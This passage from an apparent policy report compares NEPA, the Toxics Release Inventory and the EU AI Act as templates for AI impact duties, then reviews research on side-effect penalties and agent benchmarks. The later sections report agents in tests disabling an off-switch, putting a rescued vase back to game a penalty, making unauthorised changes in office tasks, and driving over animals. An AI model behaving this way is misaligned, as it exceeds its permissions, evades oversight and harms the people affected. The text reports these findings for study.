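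The criticism that NEPA causes delay is therefore much stronger for large, contested projects than for the law as a whole. Zapatka and Landau found that 91% of reviews of energy-related actions were categorical exclusions. But a few big projects can matter more than thousands of minor ones, and the typical review is a poor guide to the risk facing investors in big projects.

### Is it box-ticking?

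A different complaint is that agencies write long studies to satisfy judges and then do what they had already planned. Bennon and Wilson cite a 2010 study in which Forest Service officials said they often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental impact when deciding whether a project needed an impact statement.

The best evidence against this charge comes from *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment on United States federal environmental decisions* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025), which examined 108 impact statements over 22 years. It found that public comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. In 45 of the 108, agencies changed their plans for reducing harm and credited the comments. They switched to an entirely new preferred option much less often.

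These results depend on the agencies' own explanations, and agencies have an obvious reason to say they listened. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* used software to compare the text of draft and final statements on water and energy projects, and found no substantive change in emphasis. Both findings can be true, because moving an access road away from a stream is a real improvement but hardly changes how much of a document is about water.

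Both studies could also miss NEPA's largest effect. If officials abandon their worst ideas because they know they would have to publish an environmental study, there is no draft of those ideas to compare with anything. Bennon and Wilson think it reasonable to conclude that NEPA has helped the environment, but note that nobody can observe what the United States would be like without it. They rightly apply the same caution to its economic costs.

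### Narrowing the duty since 2023

The 2023 page limits and deadlines mainly affected how agencies write their studies. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed what they must study, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had ruled that the federal board approving the line should have examined the effects of the additional oil drilling and refining. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025).

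Agencies no longer have to study separate projects upstream or downstream of the one they are approving. Judges must also give agencies substantial freedom to decide how much detail is enough. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) quotes the majority's one-word summary of the principle for courts, "Deference". Courts also no longer have to cancel an approval while the agency corrects a flawed study, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

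A duty to weigh AI's effects in advance, if modelled on NEPA as it now stands, could therefore leave out indirect effects, such as the extra oil that an AI drilling model makes profitable to extract. There is a practical argument for the Court's limit on which effects must be studied, though, because a study of everything that might follow from a railway would never end.

Agencies have done well in court since. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, count 32 substantive appeals rulings in 2025, of which agencies won 22 outright and lost three. But the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) expects *Seven County* to shift litigation risk rather than remove it, with state and local laws mattering more.

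The Trump administration has also repealed the government-wide regulations on how agencies must apply NEPA. The repeal took effect in April 2025 and became final in January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA* (2026).

Congress may go further. The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025, and on 19 November 2026 the Senate voted 62–33 for a broader bill, which now goes to the House. The Senate bill would generally give opponents 150 days to sue. According to Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), courts could usually no longer cancel an approval or halt a project over a NEPA violation. They would send the study back with a deadline for fixing it, and construction could presumably continue in the meantime. This would address much of the complaint about delay, but it would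 also remove a reluctant agency's main reason to do the study properly.

The Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026) reports that both clean-energy and oil and gas developers support the bill, while many environmental groups say it would entrench fossil fuels and make approvals harder to challenge. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), which litigates for property rights, would prefer to repeal NEPA, arguing that later laws on air, water and endangered species already protect the environment. Those laws do set limits, but they leave gaps, as in the case of the mule deer at Sandy Butte.

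### Reporting pollution after Bhopal

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The following August a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986.

One part of the act requires a plant that accidentally releases a dangerous amount of certain chemicals to notify state and local emergency officials immediately and follow up in writing. These notices are the closest equivalent to the incident reports that AI laws require. Another part created the Toxics Release Inventory, which also covers a plant's ordinary, legal pollution.

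Plants in the covered industries must report every year if they have at least ten full-time employees and handle enough of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for plants that make or process the chemical and 10,000 pounds for plants that use it in some other way. The plant reports how much it released to the air, water and land, and how much it sent elsewhere for disposal or treatment. It may estimate these amounts, because the law does not require new measurements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each named plant.

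The inventory sets no limit on pollution, but reported releases of the chemicals that were on its list from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 2000.

### Did publication cause the fall?

The EPA first published the figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, the economist James Hamilton (1995) studied how the polluters' share prices moved on the day of publication. He used each company's past performance to estimate how its shares would normally have moved with the market, and compared this with the actual change. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures.

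Hamilton's result is good evidence that the reports gave investors new information, but it doesn't show that any company polluted less. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than other companies in their industries.

But companies reported these emissions themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the companies' figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the readings. They also tested the figures against Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of real measurements where far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings followed this pattern but the companies' reports did not, which suggests that some plants were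 reporting inaccurately.

Reported pollution can also fall when actual pollution barely changes, even if every report is accurate. A plant that uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent one year and 9,900 the next can stop reporting, which removes its releases from the total. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

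Other policies changed during the same years. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA asked companies to make voluntary cuts in 17 chemicals. There was also no comparable national record from before the inventory to show whether releases were already falling. Publication probably reduced pollution somewhat, but nobody can confidently say by how much.

### What each law bought, and at what price

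| | NEPA | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Study effects before approving a project | Report each year's releases, which the EPA publishes |
| Direct cost | Often $250,000 to $2 million per impact statement, sometimes much more | About 36 hours of work per chemical, by the EPA's estimate |
| Can it delay a project? | Yes, sometimes by years | No |
| Change on record | Comments altered 62% of 108 decisions | Reported releases fell by nearly half |
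| Main doubt about the cause | Agencies decided what to credit | Plants reported on themselves while other rules tightened |

The inventory costs far less per report than a NEPA review and doesn't delay projects. But it works only on harm that continues from year to year, because it relies on companies embarrassed by one report doing better in the next. A report on the deer herd after the resort had opened would have come too late to move the resort. NEPA's expense and delays are easiest to justify for large, hard-to-reverse decisions like that one.

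The evidence that the inventory works is also somewhat stronger than the evidence for NEPA, though not as strong as the fall in reported releases suggests. Hamilton could isolate the effect of publication because it happened on a known day. Researchers can't study NEPA this way because its effects don't date from a single day, and it has applied to every federal agency for more than fifty years, so they have nothing similar to compare it with.

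### What an AI reporting rule could borrow

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both focus on serious incidents, as the accident part of the 1986 act does. A rule modelled on the inventory would instead require regular totals, including events too small to report individually. For example, a developer might report how many times its agents got around a restriction each year. Waymo's mileage reports in California already work this way, and they revealed that its cars were driving empty, which no crash report would have shown.

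Developers' incident totals would be comparable only if they used a common definition. A pound of lead is the same at every factory, but one developer might count a forbidden network request as an incident while another ignores it. Developers could also define incidents narrowly enough to stay below a reporting threshold, much as plants can stay below the thresholds for chemicals.

Publication is the other feature worth copying. Investors and journalists could react to the inventory because it listed polluters by name. Under SB 53, reports are confidential and summaries are anonymous, so they cannot tell a careful laboratory from a careless one. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report might explain how to repeat an attack, but a state could publish each company's totals without describing methods.

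Public totals would give companies a stronger reason to undercount. Researchers could use the EPA's monitors to check on the factories independently, and AI regulators would need a similar check, such as reports from the companies whose systems the agents reached or audits of a sample of activity logs.

### Where NEPA's timetable breaks down

NEPA is much harder to copy, because an agency can spend years studying one railway, while an AI agent may make its next decision within seconds. The screening step would not solve this on its own. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them needed a full study, slightly more than the share under NEPA, that single agent would require 100 impact statements a day.

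A more useful model is NEPA's *programmatic review*, in which an agency studies a whole class of projects once and then writes a shorter, "tiered" study for each site. Zapatka and Landau found that tiered impact statements on low-carbon energy took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for standard ones. The samples were small, and the 593 days exclude time already spent on the broad study. Still, a duty to weigh could apply to an AI agent in a similar way. The developer would study a type of action, such as sending cars to wait between rides, before release. The agent would then follow the resulting rule and refer unusual cases to a person.

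A study of an AI model's effects would also go out of date sooner than an environmental study. The Senate bill would let agencies rely on a programmatic review for ten years instead of five, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026). Ten years may suit solar farms in a desert, but a developer can change a model's behaviour at any time with an update. An AI rule would have to define which updates require a new study. If every update did, developers might put off safety fixes to avoid the paperwork.

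Court review would also suit AI poorly, because a judge could take two years to find a study inadequate, and the developer might have retired the model by then. A regulator could instead check the study before release, or test whether the system follows the rule.

Under either check, a company could still study the harm thoroughly and then ignore it, which is the weakness *Robertson* exposed. NEPA at least makes officials answer public comments before they decide. An AI law could likewise require developers to hold a short comment period and answer the comments before release, but if it required nothing more, a developer could still release a system that its own study predicted would cause severe harm.

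## The EU AI Act: how a duty to assess environmental risk was proposed and mostly dropped

The European Union nearly adopted a duty to assess the environmental effects of AI, and parts of it would have been stricter than NEPA. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for many amendments to the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Several amendments required companies to assess the environmental harm their systems might do. Negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed most of those requirements before the Act became law in 2024.

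To compare the two texts, suppose a company sells software that decides how much water and fertiliser each field on a farm receives. Farmers judge it by their harvests, so it tends to apply slightly too much fertiliser. The excess nitrogen drains into a river, where algae multiply, and after several years the fish die. If 1,000 farms of 50 hectares each lose an extra 10 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, each farm adds only half a tonne, but together they add 500 tonnes.

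### What Parliament proposed

The Act distinguishes *providers*, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from *deployers*, which use them in their work. In the example, the software company is the provider and each farm is a deployer. The strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes hiring, lending, policing and critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety certification, such as a lift.

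The European Parliament's amended Article 9 on risk management, officially published in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), required providers of high-risk systems to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks to the environment, as well as to health, safety and fundamental rights. They had to keep doing this throughout a system's life and reduce the risks as far as technically feasible. Any remaining risk had to be one they could reasonably judge acceptable. A provider that expected its system to cause severe pollution therefore could not simply record the fact and carry on, as the US Forest Service could with expected harm to the mule deer.

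Article 14 required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could supervise them, partly to prevent environmental harm. For fertiliser software, this might mean letting an agronomist see the planned doses and stop them. Other amendments required providers to build in tools for recording a system's energy use and environmental impact, and to warn deployers about known conditions in which the system might damage the environment.

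Article 28b covered all foundation models (which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models), including open-source ones, whatever people used them for. Before releasing a model, the developer had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable environmental risks, both before and during development. It also had to document any risks it could not remove. The article did not forbid releasing a model with such risks, so in this respect it resembled NEPA.

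Article 29a required deployers to assess the likely effects of a system on the Annex III list before using it, including any foreseeable harm to the environment, and to write a detailed plan for reducing the harm. Larger deployers also had to notify the national regulator and give groups representing affected people six weeks to respond. If a deployer could not find a workable plan, it was not allowed to use the system. In *Robertson*, the US Supreme Court had refused to read a requirement for such a plan into NEPA.

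Finally, Article 4a set out principles for every AI system, including that companies should develop and use it "in a sustainable and environmentally friendly manner". But companies only had to make their "best efforts" to follow these principles, and for systems outside the high-risk category they could do so through voluntary codes, without any new obligations.

### Feasible duties tied to the wrong list

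*The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act* (Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger, 2023), a policy brief for the German environmental research organisation Öko-Institut, found the proposed duties technically feasible and proportionate. For example, large cloud companies already told customers how much energy their computing used, and software could estimate a program's emissions as developers wrote it. The brief also cited research suggesting that the choice of model, processor and data centre could reduce a system's carbon footprint by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

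Most of this evidence concerns the electricity that AI uses. The brief also discusses harm from what AI systems do, such as excess fertiliser and driverless cars that circle instead of parking. For these harms, it argues mainly by analogy with other environmental laws, which already make companies manage complex and uncertain risks. The analogy is reasonable, but it does not show that a software company could predict how much nitrogen would reach a river.

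The brief mainly criticizes the high-risk list, which the Commission had drawn up for other reasons and Parliament barely changed. Companies would therefore have examined environmental risks mainly in systems with little effect on the environment, while more damaging systems could have escaped the duties.

Article 29a had an extreme form of this problem. Critical infrastructure was the only area of Annex III in which environmental harm could make a system high-risk, and the article exempted that area. It also left out AI in regulated products such as machinery. A company that used AI to sort job applications would have had to consider the environment, but a water company that used AI to control its supply would not. Annex III did not include farming, so no version of the fertiliser system would have needed the deployer's assessment.

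Gailhofer and colleagues wanted to add to the list AI that controls either water facilities or industrial sites covered by EU rules on major accidents and industrial emissions. This would have improved the list but probably still missed the fertiliser software, because an ordinary crop farm is not an industrial site. A threshold based on scale, such as the total area of farmland a system manages, would catch damage from many small users better than a list of dangerous places.

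Parliament's version would have let the Commission later add uses that threatened the environment to the list of high-risk uses, and would have required it to treat environmental damage as difficult to reverse. Under the final Act, the Commission can add only uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and only within areas already on the list.

### What became voluntary, documented or deferred

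The final Act names environmental protection in its statement of purpose, but Articles 9 and 14 now mention only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The deployer's assessment became Article 27, which applies mainly to public bodies, companies that provide public services, lenders, and life and health insurers. It does not mention the environment or forbid deployers from using a system if they have no plan to reduce the harm. Article 4a's principle now appears only in the preamble, which creates no duties.

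A lawyer could argue that "fundamental rights" in Article 9 includes environmental protection, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an article on it and the Act's statement of purpose refers to the Charter. But Parliament had listed the environment separately, and the final text left it out, which suggests that the legislators intended a narrower duty.

Article 95 made environmental assessment voluntary. The Commission's AI Office and national governments must help companies draw up codes of conduct, which may include assessing and minimising a system's environmental impact, but the fertiliser company would not have to sign one.

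The duty to measure energy use shrank to a documentation requirement. Developers of general-purpose models must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to the AI Office if it asks. Open-source models are exempt unless they are among the most capable. Providers of high-risk systems must document the computing resources they used in development. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (Le Goff, 2025) criticises these rules for largely neglecting the energy that systems consume in use, which is often a significant share of the total.

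Article 112 left further action to a review. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must report on progress towards energy-efficiency standards for general-purpose models, say whether binding measures are needed, and evaluate how well the voluntary codes work, including on environmental sustainability.

Nearly all of the remaining provisions concern the resources that AI consumes. A company could comply with them all by running its fertiliser software on an efficient computer, without reducing the pollution in the river.

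### Reporting environmental harm under Article 73

Article 73 still requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including serious harm to the environment, to the authority in the country where they occurred. The deadline depends on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. For environmental harm, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. A deployer that discovers the harm must tell the provider immediately. The provider must then investigate, and the authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

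The final Act defines a serious incident more narrowly than the Commission's proposal and Parliament's amendment did. Both earlier versions included events that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm, which would have covered near misses, but the final Act includes only events that do lead to it. For slow pollution, this change probably matters more than the length of the deadline. Under the earlier wording, the provider of a high-risk system might have had to report in the first year, when water samples showed nitrogen rising. Now the duty begins only once the harm is serious, which could be after the fish have died.

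Slow pollution is also hard to recognise as an incident, because the fertiliser software never malfunctions. The provider can add up the doses across its customers, but it has nothing to report until someone links the river's condition to its product.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But later in November 2025 the Commission still described the guidance as "under preparation", and it does not appear to have published a final version since.

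The Commission's draft guidance could remove the duty to report environmental harm where it would be most useful. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that another EU law already requires operators in essential sectors, such as energy and water, to report disruptions within 24 hours. In those sectors, the draft would require a separate report under the AI Act only for violations of fundamental rights. But pollution does not always disrupt a service, so if an AI system at a water company damaged a river without interrupting the water supply, the company might not have to report it under either law.

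Article 73 gives regulators a reason to resist this reading because it limits the exemption to providers with "equivalent" reporting duties under other EU laws, and a duty to report disruptions is hardly equivalent to a duty to report pollution. The provider of the AI system may also be a software company that the other law does not cover. The final guidance should settle whether this reading is correct.

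### Environmental harm as a systemic risk

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, including assessing "systemic risks". The voluntary Code of Practice gives risks to the environment as an example of what to consider when identifying systemic risks, but it names only four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that signs the Code must therefore consider environmental harm, but may decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

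The Act's definition of systemic risk gives some support to treating environmental harm as systemic. Such a risk can involve foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole that spreads through the many products built on a model. If 1,000 farms used software built on the same model, and the model made the same mistake about fertiliser on all of them, the resulting damage to a river would fit this part of the definition well.

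But the risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and even a very simple program can over-fertilise a field. The argument is stronger for harm that only a highly capable system could cause, for example if AI agents ran a chemical plant with little supervision.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of whether technical standards are ready,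 so companies should not count on another extension.

The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 73, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Systems on the market before the new dates also remain outside the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On the most natural reading, Article 73 therefore has almost no practical effect before December 2027.

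The duties on general-purpose models were not delayed, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, Article 55 is therefore the only part of the Act likely to require a company to report environmental harm, and it covers only the most capable models.

The Omnibus made two other changes that matter for farm equipment. First, it removed machinery from the products to which the Act's main duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add similar requirements to the EU's machinery law, including one on incident reporting, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Second, it narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only optimises performance does not count unless its failure would endanger people or property. Fertiliser software would usually fall outside this definition because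 its purpose is to improve the harvest, but it might qualify if a failure could contaminate drinking water.

### Who would have to do what about the river

The answer depends on where the company's software runs.

| Where the software runs | Parliament's text, 2023 | Final Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On a farm, as a planning tool | Best efforts to be environmentally friendly; voluntary codes | Voluntary codes |
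| In the safety controls of a public water supply | If the environmental risk is significant, the provider assesses and reduces it before sale and throughout use | From December 2027, the provider assesses risks to health, safety and rights, and reports serious environmental harm within 15 days unless exempt |
| In the safety controls of certified farm machinery | Provider assesses and reduces environmental risk before sale and throughout use | Machinery law must contain similar risk and reporting duties by August 2028, without Parliament's environmental assessment |
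| On a general-purpose model | Model's developer assesses foreseeable environmental risks before and during development | Model's developer documents energy use; developers of the most capable models also assess systemic risks and report serious harm |

Neither text contains a firm duty covering the planning tool, which is the most likely cause of the pollution. Parliament's version would have made more difference for water systems and machinery. If a foundation model powered the planning tool, Parliament's duty on model developers would have applied, but a developer whose model had thousands of uses might not have thought of nitrogen in a particular river.

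Other EU laws protect the river. The Nitrates Directive of 1991, for example, requires governments to restrict how farmers use fertiliser in areas where nitrates threaten the water. If these rules are strict enough and inspectors enforce them, a separate duty on the software company adds little. But the rules apply to each farm separately, and only the company can see that its software is making the same small mistake on all 1,000 farms.

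### Why the text became narrower

The final negotiations took place behind closed doors, and the Act does not explain why the environmental duties disappeared. Gailhofer and colleagues, writing before those negotiations ended, plausibly presumed that even Parliament had kept its list narrow because it did not want to appear to hold back innovation. They also thought broad duties may have seemed inappropriate while so little was known about how serious the harm could be. That lack of knowledge is also a reason to gather more information, so they proposed giving independent researchers access to companies' data and letting environmental groups bring complaints.

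Environmental duties also fit poorly in the Act because, as Le Goff notes, it is a product-safety law, and such laws mostly protect people from dangerous products. Harm that builds up across thousands of safe products is easier to leave to environmental law. Le Goff doubts, however, that the EU's other rules fill the gap. One directive requires large companies to publish information about their environmental impact, but he finds no sanctions in it. Another requires them to look for environmental harm in their supply chains, but the EU has postponed it.

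The legislators were more open about their reasons for the 2026 delay, citing late technical standards, member states' slowness in setting up their regulators, and higher costs for companies than expected. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus did too little. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", since the EU has mostly given itself more time.

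The delay gives some support to the narrower text. The EU could not produce standards for health and safety on time, and standards for measuring a system's indirect effect on a river would probably have taken even longer. That would have justified introducing the environmental assessments later. It is a much weaker reason for removing near misses from the reporting duty, because a provider does not need a new standard to tell an authority that nitrogen is rising downstream of its customers.

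## Experiments with AI agents built to limit their side effects

A legal duty to weigh effects on outsiders assumes that someone can build a system that weighs them. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for more than a decade, mostly out of concern about accidents. A designer can easily reward a robot for crossing a room, but cannot list everything in the room that it should leave alone. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects that would work without such a list.

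### The impact penalty

The agents in the early experiments used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more of a numerical reward. An *impact penalty* lowers the reward according to how much the agent changes its surroundings:

reward − λ × impact

The weight λ (lambda) sets how many points of reward one unit of impact costs. Suppose a robot can cross a factory by a short path that earns 10 points and has an impact of 6, because it knocks over some equipment. A longer path earns 8 points and has an impact of 1. The robot takes the longer path if

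8 − λ > 10 − 6λ

which is true whenever λ is above 0.4. It can also stand still, which earns nothing and has no impact. If λ is above 8, standing still becomes its best option.

| Weight λ | Short path | Longer path | Standing still | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Short path |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 0 | Short path |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | Longer path |
| 10 | −50 | −2 | 0 | Standing still |

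This λ serves the same purpose as the weight in the circling car's software. But the $10 that an hour of circling costs other people was an assumption in that example, whereas the robot needs a way to calculate its impact.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed measuring impact by how much an action changes what the agent could still achieve. A robot that smashes a machine can no longer use it for anything, so the damage lowers its prospects at many other tasks, including tasks its designers have not thought of yet. The method is called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). In the version used by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward is

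R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

- *s* is the current situation, *a* is a possible action, and ∅ is doing nothing.
- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task, and R_AUP(s, a) is what remains after the penalty.
- *n* is the number of *auxiliary goals*, other goals that serve only to measure impact.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Rewards further in the future count for slightly less.
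- Σ adds up the changes across all the auxiliary goals, and λ is the weight, as before.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. If the robot does nothing, it could still earn 20 on one and 15 on the other. If it knocks over the equipment, it could earn 12 and 19. The changes are 8 and 4, so the impact of the short path is their average, 6.

The second goal became easier, and the formula penalises that change too. An agent that disables its own off-switch can achieve more at almost any goal because it can keep working, so a penalty only for making goals harder would not discourage this.

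### SafeLife

The 2019 experiments used five tiny grids, each with one possible side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it couldn't be retrieved. The full version of AUP, which could plan nine steps ahead, avoided the side effect in every grid. Its auxiliary goals were random, and in the crate test as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, introduced a much harder test. It is based on the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. One careless move can therefore set off changes across the grid.

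The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red patterns. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which are fragile. The side-effect score compares the green patterns at the end with what they would have been if the agent had never acted, and the best possible score is zero.

Agents trained only to earn points caused 30–50% less damage once they had learned to focus on the task. After that, they kept improving at the task but became no safer, because the quickest route often meant trampling a green pattern.

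Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a program generated from what the agent saw while moving at random. Nothing in the training identified the green patterns as important. They compared these agents with a standard agent that had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with the standard agent | Reward, compared with the standard agent |
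|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, did better on side effects in the second and fourth tasks. But in the third task, where the board changed by itself, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

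These results are encouraging for a penalty that uses no information about what people value, but the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. Training on more levels tended to increase the side effects, though they stayed below the standard agent's. As the researchers raised the penalty's weight, λ, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving, like the robot in the last row of the first table.

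A more recent method, from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts the weight λ while the agent is working, to control how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. This removes some of the guesswork in choosing the weight, but somebody still has to define a bad outcome.

### Problems with measuring impact

An impact penalty has to compare the agent's action with some baseline, and each obvious choice causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, so it may interfere with things that were supposed to happen. On an otherwise empty SafeLife board, such an agent would destroy the cells that produce new life to keep the board from changing.

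Penalizing the agent for differences from a world in which it never acted avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose a robot earns a point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is about to destroy it. Without the robot the vase would be broken, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays whole. The robot therefore scores highest by collecting the point and then putting the vase back on the belt. In the 2019 experiments, agents penalized in this way put the vase back.

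Turner and colleagues solved the vase problem by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the robot has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so there is no reason to put it back. But Wainwright and Eckersley point out that for an agent driving a car, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel. A designer could replace doing nothing with a safer default, such as pulling over, but the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was pulling over when it did so.

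Delayed effects are another difficulty. In one of the 2019 tests, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. A comparison that looks one step ahead misses most of the effect, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. At the discount rate in that experiment, the penalty is 1, while the full effect is worth 250. The full version of AUP, which planned nine steps ahead, left the switch alone. A version that planned just as far but penalised only losses still disabled it, so planning ahead was not enough by itself. Both versions had a perfect model of a very small world. No such model exists for nitrogen that takes years to kill the fish in a river.

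Small harms can also add up even when no single action looks serious. Comparing each step with doing nothing makes this worse, because the baseline already includes any damage the agent has done. Harm can also build up across many agents, as with the circling cars, so a designer would have to measure the impact of the whole fleet.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that an action can count as low impact under AUP and still be harmful, because AUP measures changes in what the agent can achieve. Poisoning a stranger might leave a robot just as able to assemble widgets, while a highly beneficial act, such as repairing a broken power line, could greatly change what the robot can do. Designers could add auxiliary goals that depend on the stranger's health. Turner and colleagues suggest something similar for ordinary tasks, such as first training an agent to handle vases so that it later avoids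 breaking them. But then the designers have to decide whose interests to include, which is the same political question as who should set the weights for driverless cars.

### Office agents that do too much

Most of today's AI agents run on language models, which follow written instructions and have no λ for a designer to increase. No one can calculate Qᵢ for every email and calendar entry in an office either, so researchers now test whether these agents avoid side effects.

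*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket has gone beyond the request. In another, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject, so the agent should ask which one to forward.

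The agents completed 89.2% of the tasks and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. About half of those runs had an effect visible outside the organisation. Agents made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of runs when the request was ambiguous, even though their instructions told them to ask in such cases, and in 8.4% when it was clear. Models also differed much more in how often they made unauthorised changes than in how many tasks they completed. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Stronger models have come out since, so the current rates may be lower.

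The test measures whether an agent stays within its permissions, not whether it causes harm. It counts an unauthorised comment on the ticket as a failure even when the comment is helpful, but doesn't penalise an authorised email that harms someone. The circling car would get a perfect score because it does only what its owner allows.

Other tests check for damage more directly. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) modifies existing programming tasks so that an agent might cause harm along the way, and adds an automatic check for that harm to the original check for success. It can therefore catch an agent that passes the original check while damaging something else. The paper also describes ClashBench, which tests whether an agent finishes its own task by disrupting another already running.

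### What an agent will pay to spare an animal

A duty to weigh harm matters most when avoiding the harm means giving something up, as it usually does. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated farm, where nine language models each ran two tractors that had to bring in corn before a shift ended. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model had to choose between driving over the animal and going around it. Driving over it used no extra fuel, while going around usually took 2 units, about 1% of a full tank.

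The models also encountered rocks, which damaged the tractor if hit. All nine avoided nearly every rock, so they understood the controls and the prices. One version of the instructions said that the models' score depended partly on acting as moral agents, but did not mention animals. The other version did not mention morality.

| Model | Animals driven over, with the morality instruction | Without it |
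|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% with the instruction. Its run without the instruction was not comparable because its reasoning was effectively switched off.

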